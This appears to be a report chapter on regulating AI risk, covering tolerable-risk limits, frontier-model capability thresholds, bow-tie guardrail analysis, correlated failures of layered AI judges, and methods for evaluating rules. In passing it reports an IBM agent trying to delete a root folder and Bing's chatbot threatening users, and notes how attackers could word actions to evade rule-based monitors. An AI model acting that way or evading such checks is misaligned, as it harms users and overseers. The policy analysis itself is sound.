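British industrial safety regulation combines an upper limit on risk with a duty to keep reducing risk below that limit. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive suggested limiting the yearly risk of death to 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It regarded a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. These figures are guidance, but the law requires risk to be reduced "so far as is reasonably practicable".

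The courts explained that phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This is stricter than Learned Hand's test, which compares cost with expected loss. Suppose a $600,000 guardrail would remove $500,000 of expected harm. Hand's test would not require it, but British law probably would, because a cost 1.2 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The executive has no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so companies still have to use judgement.

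Under the same limits, a widely used chatbot can keep every user's risk tolerable and still cause many deaths. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example, which harms someone in one of every 10 million conversations, causes a death each time. A person who holds ten conversations a year is then right at the edge of broadly acceptable risk, and someone who holds 1,000 is at the upper limit. If nobody holds more than 1,000, every user is within the limit, but a billion conversations a year would still lead to about 100 deaths.

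For accidents that kill 50 or more people, the executive has a separate limit of one in 5,000 a year for a single industrial site. That limit would not apply here, because the chatbot's victims die one at a time. An AI regulator that borrowed the British approach would therefore need to add a limit on total deaths. The duty to reduce risk would matter more than either limit, since a precaution that costs very little per conversation could save many lives.

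### A common limit for frontier models

Frontier developers mostly choose their own limits. Anterola and colleagues compared how three of them defined a dangerous level of cyberattack ability. Google DeepMind referred to additional expected harm "at severe scale", OpenAI described what the model could do, and Anthropic's policy had no such limit. The two models released in April 2026 that completed a 32-step simulated attack were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI introduced extra safeguards under its policy. Mythos Preview succeeded three times as often as GPT-5.5, but this triggered no response under Anthropic's policy.

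Anterola and colleagues proposed common minimum limits in July 2026, which companies could make stricter. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, analysts first calculate the expected harm from each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They do this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. They then adjust that figure for how the developer releases the model, since restricted access should lead to less harm than public access.

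For a model like Mythos Preview with public access, the calculation gives $67.9 billion of additional cyber harm a year. The paper's comparison figure, $1 billion, comes from California's definition of catastrophic risk. To keep the harm below that figure, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would allow.

The $67.9 billion figure is a rough illustration. The researchers chose many of the inputs themselves, and all the results scale with an estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They did not account for AI that helps defenders, although 73% of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most advanced. Excluding those crimes entirely would leave about $18 billion, and also using the lowest estimate of cybercrime losses would leave about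 $3.7 billion, still above the benchmark. The case against unrestricted public access therefore holds even if the figure is much too high, unless defenders also become much better at stopping skilled intruders.

California's $1 billion benchmark is for damage from a single incident, but the calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Nobody has decided whether $1 billion a year is tolerable, or whether that limit would apply to each model or to all models together. If it applied to each model, five models that each added $0.9 billion would all pass, though together they would add $4.5 billion. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by setting a limit on total risk and dividing it among the possible causes.

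The proposal's first trigger for cyberattacks would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards once its model completed the whole simulated attack using no more than 100 million tokens. This trigger doesn't use the dollar figures. The token limit has to be fixed because models succeed more often when they can use more tokens. The proposal also requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the proposal's method, a single success always meets that condition, however many attempts fail, so the condition doesn't protect against a lucky run. Both April models had already met this trigger, so the harder decisions concern higher levels, such as autonomous intrusion into well-defended networks.

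The researchers could not set a limit for biological weapons. No single existing test covers the whole process, has been validated by outside groups and is still hard enough to distinguish between the best models. AI developers' tests mostly measure knowledge, where models already score near the maximum. There is much less evidence about the practical steps, where an attacker is more likely to fail.

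For AI that speeds up AI research, the researchers abandoned expected harm as a measure because nobody has seen such an acceleration before. They propose comparing a new model's gain on a capability index with the company's trend over a fixed earlier period. A model would cross the limit if progress since its predecessor was at least five times the trend rate over at least three months. If a company normally gained one point a month, a model released four months after the last one would cross the limit with a gain of 20 points. This is easy to check, but it detects the acceleration only after it has happened. A company that released a model every two months would also never meet the three-month condition, so the researchers suggest comparing its new models with earlier ones than the immediate predecessor.

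Applying the proposal would require agreement on the numbers, and auditors would also need standard tests and access to company data on how often banned users get through identity checks, how often attackers bypass safeguards and monitoring, and how well the company protects the model from theft. Better estimates of attack numbers and losses would have to replace the researchers' assumptions. A public body would also need the power to order audits and impose penalties. Anterola and colleagues point out that California can currently penalise developers for failing to follow their own safety frameworks, but not for failing to meet a shared minimum standard.

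## Choosing guardrails and deciding who must apply them

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using an automated system to decide which benefit claimants had committed fraud. Of the findings that nobody reviewed, 93% were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The agency had made about 50,000 fraud findings by August 2015, and the state later confirmed that more than 20,000 were false. In a class action that the State of Michigan (2022) settled, claimants said the agency had wrongly seized their pay, tax refunds and other assets.

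A regulator could have required several kinds of guardrail for such a system. Testing, data checks and limits on access make a wrong finding less likely, just as refusals make a chatbot less likely to give dangerous help. Monitoring, a shutdown mechanism, staged release, appeals and compensation limit the harm after a failure.

Audits and reports reduce harm only if someone acts on them. Between 2014 and 2019, the Australian government's automated debt recovery scheme, Robodebt, raised 794,000 unlawful debts against about 526,000 people. Tribunals found illegality 220 times and the government ignored the findings, according to the University of Sydney (2023). Regulators who require reports should therefore specify who must respond, how soon, and who can stop the system if they don't.

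### Placing guardrails on a bow-tie

Engineers use a diagram called a bow-tie to see where each guardrail acts. The unwanted event goes in the middle, with its possible causes fanning out to the left and its possible consequences to the right. Guardrails appear as barriers on the lines connecting the event to its causes and consequences. A barrier on the left may stop a cause from leading to the event, and one on the right may stop the event from doing more damage.

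For the Michigan system, the event could be the agency wrongly finding a claimant guilty of fraud. The causes and consequences below are examples, not a full account of what went wrong there.

| Side | Cause or consequence | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Left | The system relies on wrong or outdated pay records | Data checks |
| Left | The program treats an innocent discrepancy as fraud | Tests on old cases with known outcomes |
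| Left | A finding makes no sense, but nobody looks at it | Human review before the agency issues it |
| Right | The claimant misses the chance to object | Notice and time to respond |
| Right | The agency takes wages or a tax refund | No collection until an appeal is over |
| Right | The same mistake hits thousands of people | Monitoring and a shut-off |
| Right | The claimant falls behind on rent | A quick refund and compensation |

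Claimants won safeguards in an earlier settlement, including notice and time to respond, as Michigan Public reported in *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017).

Whether a guardrail belongs on the left, as prevention, or on the right, as damage control, depends on which event the regulator puts in the middle. In an example where an AI model provides information on biological weapons, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) places output filtering on the right. That is correct if the event is the model writing the dangerous text, but the filter belongs on the left if the event is a user receiving it. The regulator should define the event first, or a developer could count the same filter as prevention in one document and damage control in another.

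Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, asked 35 developers at IBM to draw a bow-tie for a risk in the AI agents they were building. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks itself, for example by running other software. One of these agents had tried to find and delete a computer's root folder. Developers had added barriers on both sides of the bow-tie, including limits on which tools and data an agent could use, checks on its work, time limits, and actions users could undo. But they lacked reliable ways to tell whether these measures worked, and 12 of the 35 described a trade-off with the agent's performance. For example, an agent that can't delete anything is safer but less useful to someone who needs files deleted.

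The diagram can also make a system look better protected than it is. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) points out that it assumes a straight chain of causes and ignores how controls affect one another. Touzet and colleagues give a bow-tie in which people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. It lists human oversight among the barriers on the right, which apply after the event, but the loss of control may already have disabled that oversight. Barriers can also share a weakness, which counting them won't reveal.

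### What each extra layer adds

Suppose three filters check a chatbot's answers for dangerous instructions, and each misses 10% of the dangerous answers. If the filters fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same dangerous answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose a shared weakness, such as a language the filters handle badly, defeats all three in 5% of cases. At least 5% of the dangerous answers then get through, 50 times as many as before. Each filter still misses 10% when a developer tests it alone, so the separate test results don't change. A fourth filter with the same weakness would leave the figure at 5% or more. A different kind of check that caught half of those cases would cut it to about 2.5%, even if it caught nothing else.

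The more layers of safeguards there are, the more it matters whether they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in 10 billion if they are independent and one in ten if they always fail in the same conditions. Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely against seven conditions in which they might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the failures are shared. Their analysis is theoretical, so it indicates where to look for shared failures but doesn't measure how often they happen.

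In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap directly for guardrails on AI agents. The test set contained 560 actions that a guardrail should block. Some of the guardrails were AI models acting as judges, and another used fixed rules to search each action for dangerous patterns.

| Pair of guardrails | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
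| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The fixed rules performed slightly worse than the second judge when tested alone, but were much more useful when combined with the first. Yang also added an extra pack of rules, which cut the fixed rules' misses by about 20% but caught nothing that the original rules and three AI judges together would have missed. A regulator that tests guardrails one at a time could therefore make a developer pay for an improvement that protects nobody, so it should ask for the miss rate of the whole set.

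The test that produced these figures didn't include an attacker who adapted to the guardrails. Someone who knew the rules could word an action so that none of them matched. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection drawn from areas they weren't written for. It is also unclear from the data why the AI judges overlap. Some actions may be hard for any judge to assess, and Yang's estimates of how much of the overlap this explains range from 32% to 62%.

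Two copies of one model share its faults, and different models with a common origin may share many of theirs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes software that one AI model writes, another defends and a third tests. If all three come from the same source, the second and third tend to miss the flaws that the first tends to introduce. A check by a closely related model should therefore count for less than a full extra layer of protection.

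### Stopping a faulty system early

Layers on the right of the bow-tie can greatly reduce harm even when every layer on the left has failed. Suppose a faulty update makes a benefits system wrongly accuse 500 people a week, who lose $1,000 each on average. If nobody notices for 20 weeks, 10,000 people lose $10 million. If staff check a random sample of findings each week and stop the system after the first week, 500 people lose $500,000. Sampling cuts the harm by 95% in this case, even though a faulty update is as likely as before.

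A small sample is enough to reveal the problem when most decisions are wrong. At the 93% error rate of Michigan's unreviewed findings, a random sample of ten would have contained about nine false accusations. If the 20,000 confirmed false findings were spread evenly over the nearly two years the state's system ran, there were roughly 900 a month, so shutting the system off after two months would have limited the total to about 1,800. Detecting rarer errors takes larger samples, just as it takes more tests before release.

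Staged release similarly limits how many people a fault can affect before anyone finds it. An agency could start with one county, for example. Shutting software off can also cause harm. An agency can stop fraud-detection software fairly easily, but stopping software that pays benefits leaves people without money unless staff can take over.

Compensation limits harm much less if it comes late. More than 3,000 people in Michigan shared a $20 million settlement after a legal fight of nearly nine years, according to Bridge Michigan. The money came too late to help them pay rent in 2014, and it averaged less than $6,700 each before any legal fees.

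Early detection is also of little use when the first failure does all the damage. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, split the expected harm from an AI agent into the probability of a harmful action, its severity and how far it spreads in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They prove that no amount of detection can replace prevention if the harm is irreversible. The proof assumes that a reviewer can't intercept the irreversible action, so the conclusion is less surprising than it sounds. It applies once a developer has published a dangerous model for anyone to download, but not to an agent that has to wait for a person's approval before it deletes a database.

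### One budget, two ways to spend it

Suppose the benefits system also makes 2,000 scattered mistakes a year, each costing one person $1,000, and the faulty update has a 10% chance of happening each year. The regulator can require $1 million of guardrails, and each of the three options costs $500,000 a year (all the figures are invented). The last column raises losses, in thousands of dollars, to the power of 1.5, as in the earlier example of severity weighting.

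| Guardrail | Effect | Expected harm prevented | Fall in severity-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Scattered mistakes fall from 2,000 to 1,000 | $1 million | 1,000 |
| Tests before each update | Chance of a faulty update falls from 10% to 5% | $0.5 million | 50,000 |
| Weekly samples and a shut-off | A faulty update harms 500 people, not 10,000 | $0.95 million | 98,900 |

A regulator using probability-based assessment wants things to go wrong less often. It would choose data checks and tests rather than weekly samples, because sampling doesn't reduce how often scattered mistakes or faulty updates occur.

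A severity-weighted regulator would start with weekly samples because they reduce the largest loss. Data checks would come second because they lower the score by 1,000. Halving the chance of a faulty update would lower it by only about 560, since such an update costs just $500,000 once the samples are in place.

In this example, the severity-weighted choice also prevents more expected harm, $1.95 million against $1.5 million. With different numbers, it could prevent less. If the chance of a faulty update were only 1% and the budget covered one guardrail, a regulator who weights severity would still choose weekly samples, which would prevent $95,000 of expected harm a year, while data checks would prevent $1 million.

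The result also depends on treating the faulty update as a single harm of $10 million. A regulator that counted it as 10,000 separate losses of $1,000 would give it no extra weight for severity. Severity weighting also doesn't always favour limiting damage over preventing it. For a model that could help someone start an epidemic, the same regulator would put most of its money into access limits and refusals, because few measures on the right of the bow-tie could undo the harm.

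### How a weak rule can lower safety

The regulator then has to decide who must apply each guardrail, often when more than one company is involved. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Laufer gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. A large developer trains the general-purpose model and tests it broadly. A medical software company adapts it, checks it on clinical work and watches for errors. The developer can't foresee every clinical use, and the medical company can't easily find weaknesses in the model it bought. Responsibility can be unclear even within one firm. Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 developers, and 15 described limited responsibility for risks from parts that other teams had built or that they considered outside their job.

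It may seem natural to regulate the medical company, which knows most about how the product will be used. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how that could make the product less safe. Their paper, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2026, treats the problem as a game with four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the general developer, the specialist that adapts the model, or both.
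2. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety.
3. The specialist adapts the model and can add more safety.
4. The two firms share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

Either firm can walk away, and then both earn nothing. In the simplest version, b is the safety level that the developer reaches, t is the final level, and d is the developer's share of revenue. With the cost and revenue constants set to 1, the developer earns dt − b² and the specialist earns (1 − d)t − (t − b)². Because of the squared terms, each further step in safety costs a firm more than the last. The table shows what happens when the firms split revenue equally.

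| Minimum required | Developer provides | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 from the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 from the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 from the developer, 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the developer has a reason to invest in safety, because if it provided nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25 and revenue would halve. Under a minimum of 0.4, the specialist has to make up the whole shortfall or leave the market, so the developer can stop spending on safety and lose only a fifth of its revenue. The specialist then complies with the law and spends more than before, but the product is a fifth less safe than it would be without the law.

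A rule is weak in this sense if its minimum is no higher than the level the firms would have reached anyway. In the example, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by carrying on as before. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and this range is wider when the developer takes more of the revenue.

Laufer and colleagues prove that this happens in a broad class of cases. In a fuller version of their model, firms also invest in performance. If both firms would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule, some weak minimum on the specialist backfires. A minimum on the developer alone never backfires in their model.

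Stronger rules on both firms can raise both safety and profits. Each firm gains when the other invests in safety, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do so. A legal minimum makes that promise enforceable. The proof covers minimums slightly above what the firms already do, and it assumes that spending on safety doesn't raise or lower the cost of performance too much. In the example, a high minimum on the specialist alone also raises safety, but it leaves the specialist with no profit. Any cost missing from the equations could then drive it from the market, and a minimum set too high for both firms would have the same effect.

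It is unclear how much this matters for real laws. The main results concern two firms, and competition could change them. For example, a medical company might drop a developer that cut its safety work and buy from a rival. The theoretical model also lets a specialist add safety but never remove it, although adapting an AI model sometimes weakens its safeguards.

The most important assumption is that customers will pay more for safety. If they wouldn't, the firms would provide none without a rule, and a weak minimum would have no voluntary safety to reduce. The people Michigan falsely accused were not the system's customers, so a weak minimum backfiring is less of a worry there than for medical software whose buyers ask about errors.

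There are no field data either. Laufer writes that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law, so it is not evidence that one has backfired. Australia plans duties for frontier developers, and the EU puts duties on general-purpose models as well as on high-risk uses, so neither fits the case of a rule that covers only the companies adapting models. A government that did regulate only those companies could check for the effect by comparing how much safety testing the general developers did before and after the rule.

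## Measuring whether harm fell and what the rule cost

A rule reduces harm only if several steps follow from it. Suppose a state requires employers to hire an outside auditor to test their recruitment software for bias. Fewer applicants will be wrongly rejected only if employers comply, auditors find the faults, and employers then fix or drop the software. Regulators can easily count audits, but these are an early step. Wrong rejections are harder to count because employers keep no record of most of them.

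The early counts can be very misleading, as they were for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law there requires plants that could pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor every year. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but the true figure was 59%. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a full one cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors probably skipped some tests.

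The researchers and the state's regulator then tested a reform in which 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, no longer picked or paid their own auditors. Auditors instead got a fixed fee from a common pool, engineers rechecked a fifth of the readings, and in the second year accurate auditors earned a bonus. Auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and pollution fell by 28%. The law required an audit under both systems, so counting audits would not have shown the improvement.

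An AI developer that picks and pays its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest. Rechecking the auditor's findings would be harder than in Gujarat, because there are standard instruments for measuring dust but no equally established way to measure bias or dangerous advice.

Coglianese, in *Evaluating Regulatory Performance*, advises regulators to measure the problem that led them to write the rule. But fewer than half of OECD member countries set benchmarks and performance indicators when they design rules, according to the OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness*.

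### Before and after

The simplest study design compares harm before and after the rule. In an invented case, a new law requires chatbot companies to add safeguards and report injuries.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 15 million |
| Actual injuries | 1,000 | 900 |
| Share that companies report | 10% | 20% |
| Reports the regulator receives | 100 | 180 |
| Actual injuries per million users | 100 | 60 |

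The regulator sees only the number of users and the number of reports. Reports rise by 80%, so the law appears to have failed, even though injuries fall by 10% and injuries per user fall by 40%. Reports rise because the reporting duty increases the share of injuries that get reported. To measure the change in injuries, the regulator needs a source that the law doesn't affect, such as hospital records or a yearly survey of users.

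Early compliance can also hide the law's effect. If a developer adds its safeguards six months early, the year before the law already includes half a year of their benefit, so the measured fall in harm is too small. If developers instead rush out products before the deadline, as the EU's treatment of older hiring tools encourages, that year could be unusually bad, making the measured fall too large.

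### Comparing with a place the rule doesn't cover

Evaluators can estimate what would have happened without a rule by looking at a similar place that doesn't have it. If injuries fall from 200 to 150 in a state with the law and from 200 to 180 in a similar state without it, the evaluator credits the law with 30 fewer injuries, not 50. This works only if injuries would have changed by the same amount in both states without the law. It also fails if a company changes its product everywhere to comply with one state's law. Injuries might then fall to 150 in both states, and the comparison would show no effect. This is a serious problem for AI because developers often serve the same model nationwide.

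The best recent evidence on displacement comes from US laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. *Age verification and public adaptation* compares each state that has such a law with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states that resembles it before the law. It reports that three months after a law passed, searches for a major site that complied had fallen by about 51%. Searches for a major site that ignored the law had risen by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, by 23.6%. These percentages have different starting points, so subtracting one from another doesn't give the total effect, and they measure searches rather than visits.

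Brown, Davis and Pope, in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, get closer to the total by tracking individual people's browsing. Since 2023, 25 states have passed such laws, and several prominent sites responded by restricting access for everyone there. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top sites, 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Another 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to sites that ignored the laws, and 10 stopped. An evaluator looking only at local traffic to the restricted sites would have seen about 50 hours disappear, five times the real fall.

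Even the 10 hours don't measure harm. They include viewing by adults, which the laws were not meant to prevent, and some of those who moved may have ended up on less careful sites. A chatbot law could have a similar result if users switched to models they can download and run at home, so an evaluation needs to track users as well as the regulated product.

### Staggered dates and random inspections

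When states adopt a rule at different times, an evaluator can check whether harm falls after each start date. If it does, a national event such as the release of a safer model is a less likely explanation, because it would have to coincide with every date. But legislators tend to act when a problem is at its worst, so harm might have fallen without the rule. The estimate can also be biased if the rule's effect grows over time and the evaluator uses early adopters as a comparison for later ones. This design is hard to use for the EU's high-risk duties, which start on the same day in every member country. Older tools will stay outside the rules and could serve as a comparison, but their developers will have chosen to launch early and may differ from the rest.

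Choosing employers at random makes it easier to measure what inspections do. California's workplace safety agency picks some employers for inspection this way, and *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar employers that were eligible but not picked. Inspections cut the injury rate by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no evidence of lost jobs, lost sales or more firms closing.

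Without random selection, the inspections might have looked useless or even harmful, because inspectors often visit firms that have just had accidents, and those firms are already more dangerous. An evaluator who looks only at the inspected firms can instead overestimate the benefit, because a more normal year often follows an unusually bad one. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that standard statistical methods for matching firms can give highly inaccurate results here.

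The trial measured the effect of inspecting firms that the law already covered, not the effect of the law itself. If the uninspected firms also took more care because they feared a visit, the comparison understates the effect of the whole system. Still, an AI regulator that can't visit every employer that uses hiring software has to choose which ones to inspect, and choosing some of them at random would cost it almost nothing. The method won't work for frontier developers because there are too few of them.

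### Why one good year proves little

Suppose that one kind of AI accident happens four times a year on average and that the accidents are independent. The number in a given year then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k accidents is e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / k!. The chances of zero, one and two accidents are 1.8%, 7.3% and 14.7%, which add up to about 24%. Even if a rule had no effect, a regulator would therefore see half the average number of accidents or fewer in roughly one year out of four.

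If the rule cut the average to two accidents a year, the chance of two or fewer in a given year would be 68%, so a year that good is mild evidence in the rule's favour. Five years of data are much more informative. If the rule had no effect, the regulator would expect 20 accidents over that period, and the chance of 12 or fewer would be only about 4%. If the rule had halved the average, that chance would be 79%, so an effective rule would still fail a test requiring 12 or fewer accidents about one time in five.

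These figures assume that the regulator knows the old average exactly. If it has only three or four years of earlier records, it will need longer. It will also need longer if accidents cluster, for instance because one faulty update causes several, since yearly counts then vary more by chance. Countries could shorten the wait by using the same definitions and pooling their records, since five similar countries can together collect as much data in one year as one country collects in five.

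Pooling won't help with the rarest harms. Ruling out a 1.5% annual risk of an epidemic at 95% confidence would take nearly 200 years without one. A regulator could instead measure an earlier step, such as how often testers get past a model's safeguards, but it would have to assume how much that step matters to the final harm.

### How much harm a rule must prevent to pay for itself

A regulator who can't observe the fall in harm can still use breakeven analysis to work out how large it would have to be. The cut in probability multiplied by severity has to exceed the rule's cost:

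(p₀ − p₁) × S > C

Here p₀ and p₁ are the yearly probabilities without and with the rule, S is the severity in dollars and C is the yearly cost.

Suppose guardrails cut the annual risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths from 1.5% to 0.4%, two figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts. That cut of 1.1 percentage points would prevent an expected 1,100 deaths a year. The Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million, so the guardrails would be worth having at any cost below $15.6 billion a year.

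| Assumed fall in yearly risk | Expected deaths avoided | Breakeven cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% to 0.4% | 1,100 | $15.6 billion |
| 1.25% to 0.4% | 850 | $12.1 billion |
| 0.15% to 0.04% (forecasts ten times too high) | 110 | $1.6 billion |
| 0.125% to 0.04% (forecasts ten times too high) | 85 | $1.2 billion |

The rows that start from 1.25% are fairer because that figure comes from the same scenario as the 0.4%. The choice of starting figure matters much less than the tenfold error. A package that costs $1 billion a year passes in every row, while one that costs $5 billion a year passes only if the experts are roughly right.

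For their 0.4% estimate, the experts assumed three measures would be in place: safeguards on the models, screening by sellers of synthetic genetic material, and a government requirement that frontier models be proprietary, so that nobody could download them. The calculation has to include the downsides of all three, and the largest could be the loss of every downloadable frontier model.

On the benefit side, the epidemics in the survey had a minimum of 100,000 deaths, while *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* assumes a middle figure of 2.5 million if a lone attacker's virus spreads widely. This higher death toll is the main reason its estimate of the harm AI could add, 12,000 expected deaths a year, is so much higher than 1,100. It estimates total expected deaths from such attacks, including those with AI's help, at 14,000 a year, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000.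 The outside reviewers' middle estimate was 8,000. Guardrails would remove only part of the added harm.

Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that breakeven analysis is as helpful as it looks. He argues that agencies turn to it when they can't estimate a risk, but then they may not be able to say reliably whether the risk is above a threshold either. Officials who have approved similar projects for years without a disaster are especially likely to treat a small risk as zero.

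He also warns against asking only whether the benefit will probably exceed the cost. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and breaks even if it cuts the epidemic risk by about 0.07 percentage points. Officials see an 80% chance that it would cut the risk by only 0.01 points and a 20% chance that it would cut it by the full 1.1. The rule will probably lose money, yet its average benefit is about $3.2 billion. Officials can avoid this mistake by using the average cut in the formula rather than the most likely one.

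Breakeven reasoning can also help with harms that have no agreed price, because it shows how much value a regulator is implicitly placing on preventing them, which readers can then dispute. Sunstein (2024) gives the example of the US Department of Transportation's rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The department expected the cameras to cost between $546 million and $620 million, and perhaps as much as $924million, against measurable benefits of $265 million to $396 million. It went ahead anyway, pointing out that many victims are very young children and that some of the drivers are their own parents. According to Sunstein, the shortfall was at least $200 million on most reasonable assumptions, so the department was in effect judging that sparing families this kind of loss was worth at least that much more than the standard figures allowed.

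### Compliance, blocked uses and delay

The cost C is often as uncertain as the benefit. It includes what companies pay for tests, records and staff, and much of that is the same whatever the size of the firm. A $200,000 audit (an invented figure) would take 10% of a firm's revenue if it earns $2 million and 0.01% if it earns $2 billion.

The best-studied comparison is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The evidence review *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026) cites a study of 61 countries in which firms with heavy exposure to EU markets lost an average of 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales after the law took effect. Small technology firms lost more, while big providers of IT services had no significant decline. Some of the lost profit may have come from uses of personal data that the law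 was intended to stop, so it may not all be a loss to society. The uneven burden is still a concern for AI rules, because it could leave the market to the largest developers.

Guardrails also block people who mean no harm. In an invented example, a chatbot receives a billion requests a year, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A filter stops 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 0.1% of the others. It therefore blocks about a million legitimate requests to stop 900 dangerous ones, or roughly 1,100 for each. If a wrongful refusal costs the user $2 in lost time, the filter breaks even when stopping a dangerous request is worth about $2,200. That amount is easy to justify for requests that could lead to a death, but not for ones that could lead to an insult. Adults in the states with age-verification laws faced a similar burden when sites restricted access for all users.

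Delay is easier to overlook, because the people it harms rarely know about it. If a diagnostic tool would save 60 lives a year (again an invented figure), four more months of review would mean 20 deaths the tool would have prevented. To be justified, the review has to prevent at least as much harm by catching faults. Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite a finding that the first medical device in a new category spends about a third longer in the US approval process than later devices. The delay shrinks when regulators issue objective guidance, so part of it comes from unclear rules rather than the checking itself.

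Researchers haven't settled whether regulation reduces innovation overall. After the GDPR took effect, some firms moved from radically new products to small improvements, and venture funding fell. Other studies found more demand for privacy technology and slightly higher consumer trust. Researchers can't observe innovation directly, so they use patents or research spending as proxies. But a firm's research budget may grow because it has to pay for compliance. Comparisons between Europe and the United States are even weaker evidence, because Europe also has smaller venture capital markets and more fragmented laws.

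Vinals Musquera and Brennen find more consistent evidence that uncertainty about future rules leads firms to put off investment. If they are right, some of the cost that people attribute to AI regulation comes from governments changing their minds. The Australian government has changed course twice since 2024, so firms there may have put off investment without anyone getting the protection that rules would provide.

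### Does the evidence have to come first?

Because so little is known about benefits or costs, some politicians and researchers want stronger evidence before governments regulate. The best-known example is Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that any California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security.

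Newsom's veto message is mixed, though people often cite it as a demand for proof of harm. He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that California should adopt safety protocols with enforceable consequences. Some members of Congress who opposed the bill came closer to demanding proof, telling him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties.

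Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting for evidence can prevent it from appearing. Developers hold much of it and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used in court. Researchers study the harms that are easy to measure, and there is no data on harms that have never happened.

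Casper and colleagues base their argument on the distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in food law. Process rules govern how developers do their work, like a duty to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one.

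Casper and colleagues also compare recent calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation, and point out that one such call did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had industry ties. The undisclosed ties are a reason to check the argument closely, but they don't make it wrong. The two sides are closer than the comparison suggests, because the call proposed a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", and Casper and colleagues mostly propose rules that commit a government to very little.

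The disagreement over which rules belong in that group is harder to resolve. An outside risk assessment is a process rule if the developer only has to publish it, but it works as a substantive rule, with the delays such rules bring, if the developer can't release the model until the assessor is satisfied.

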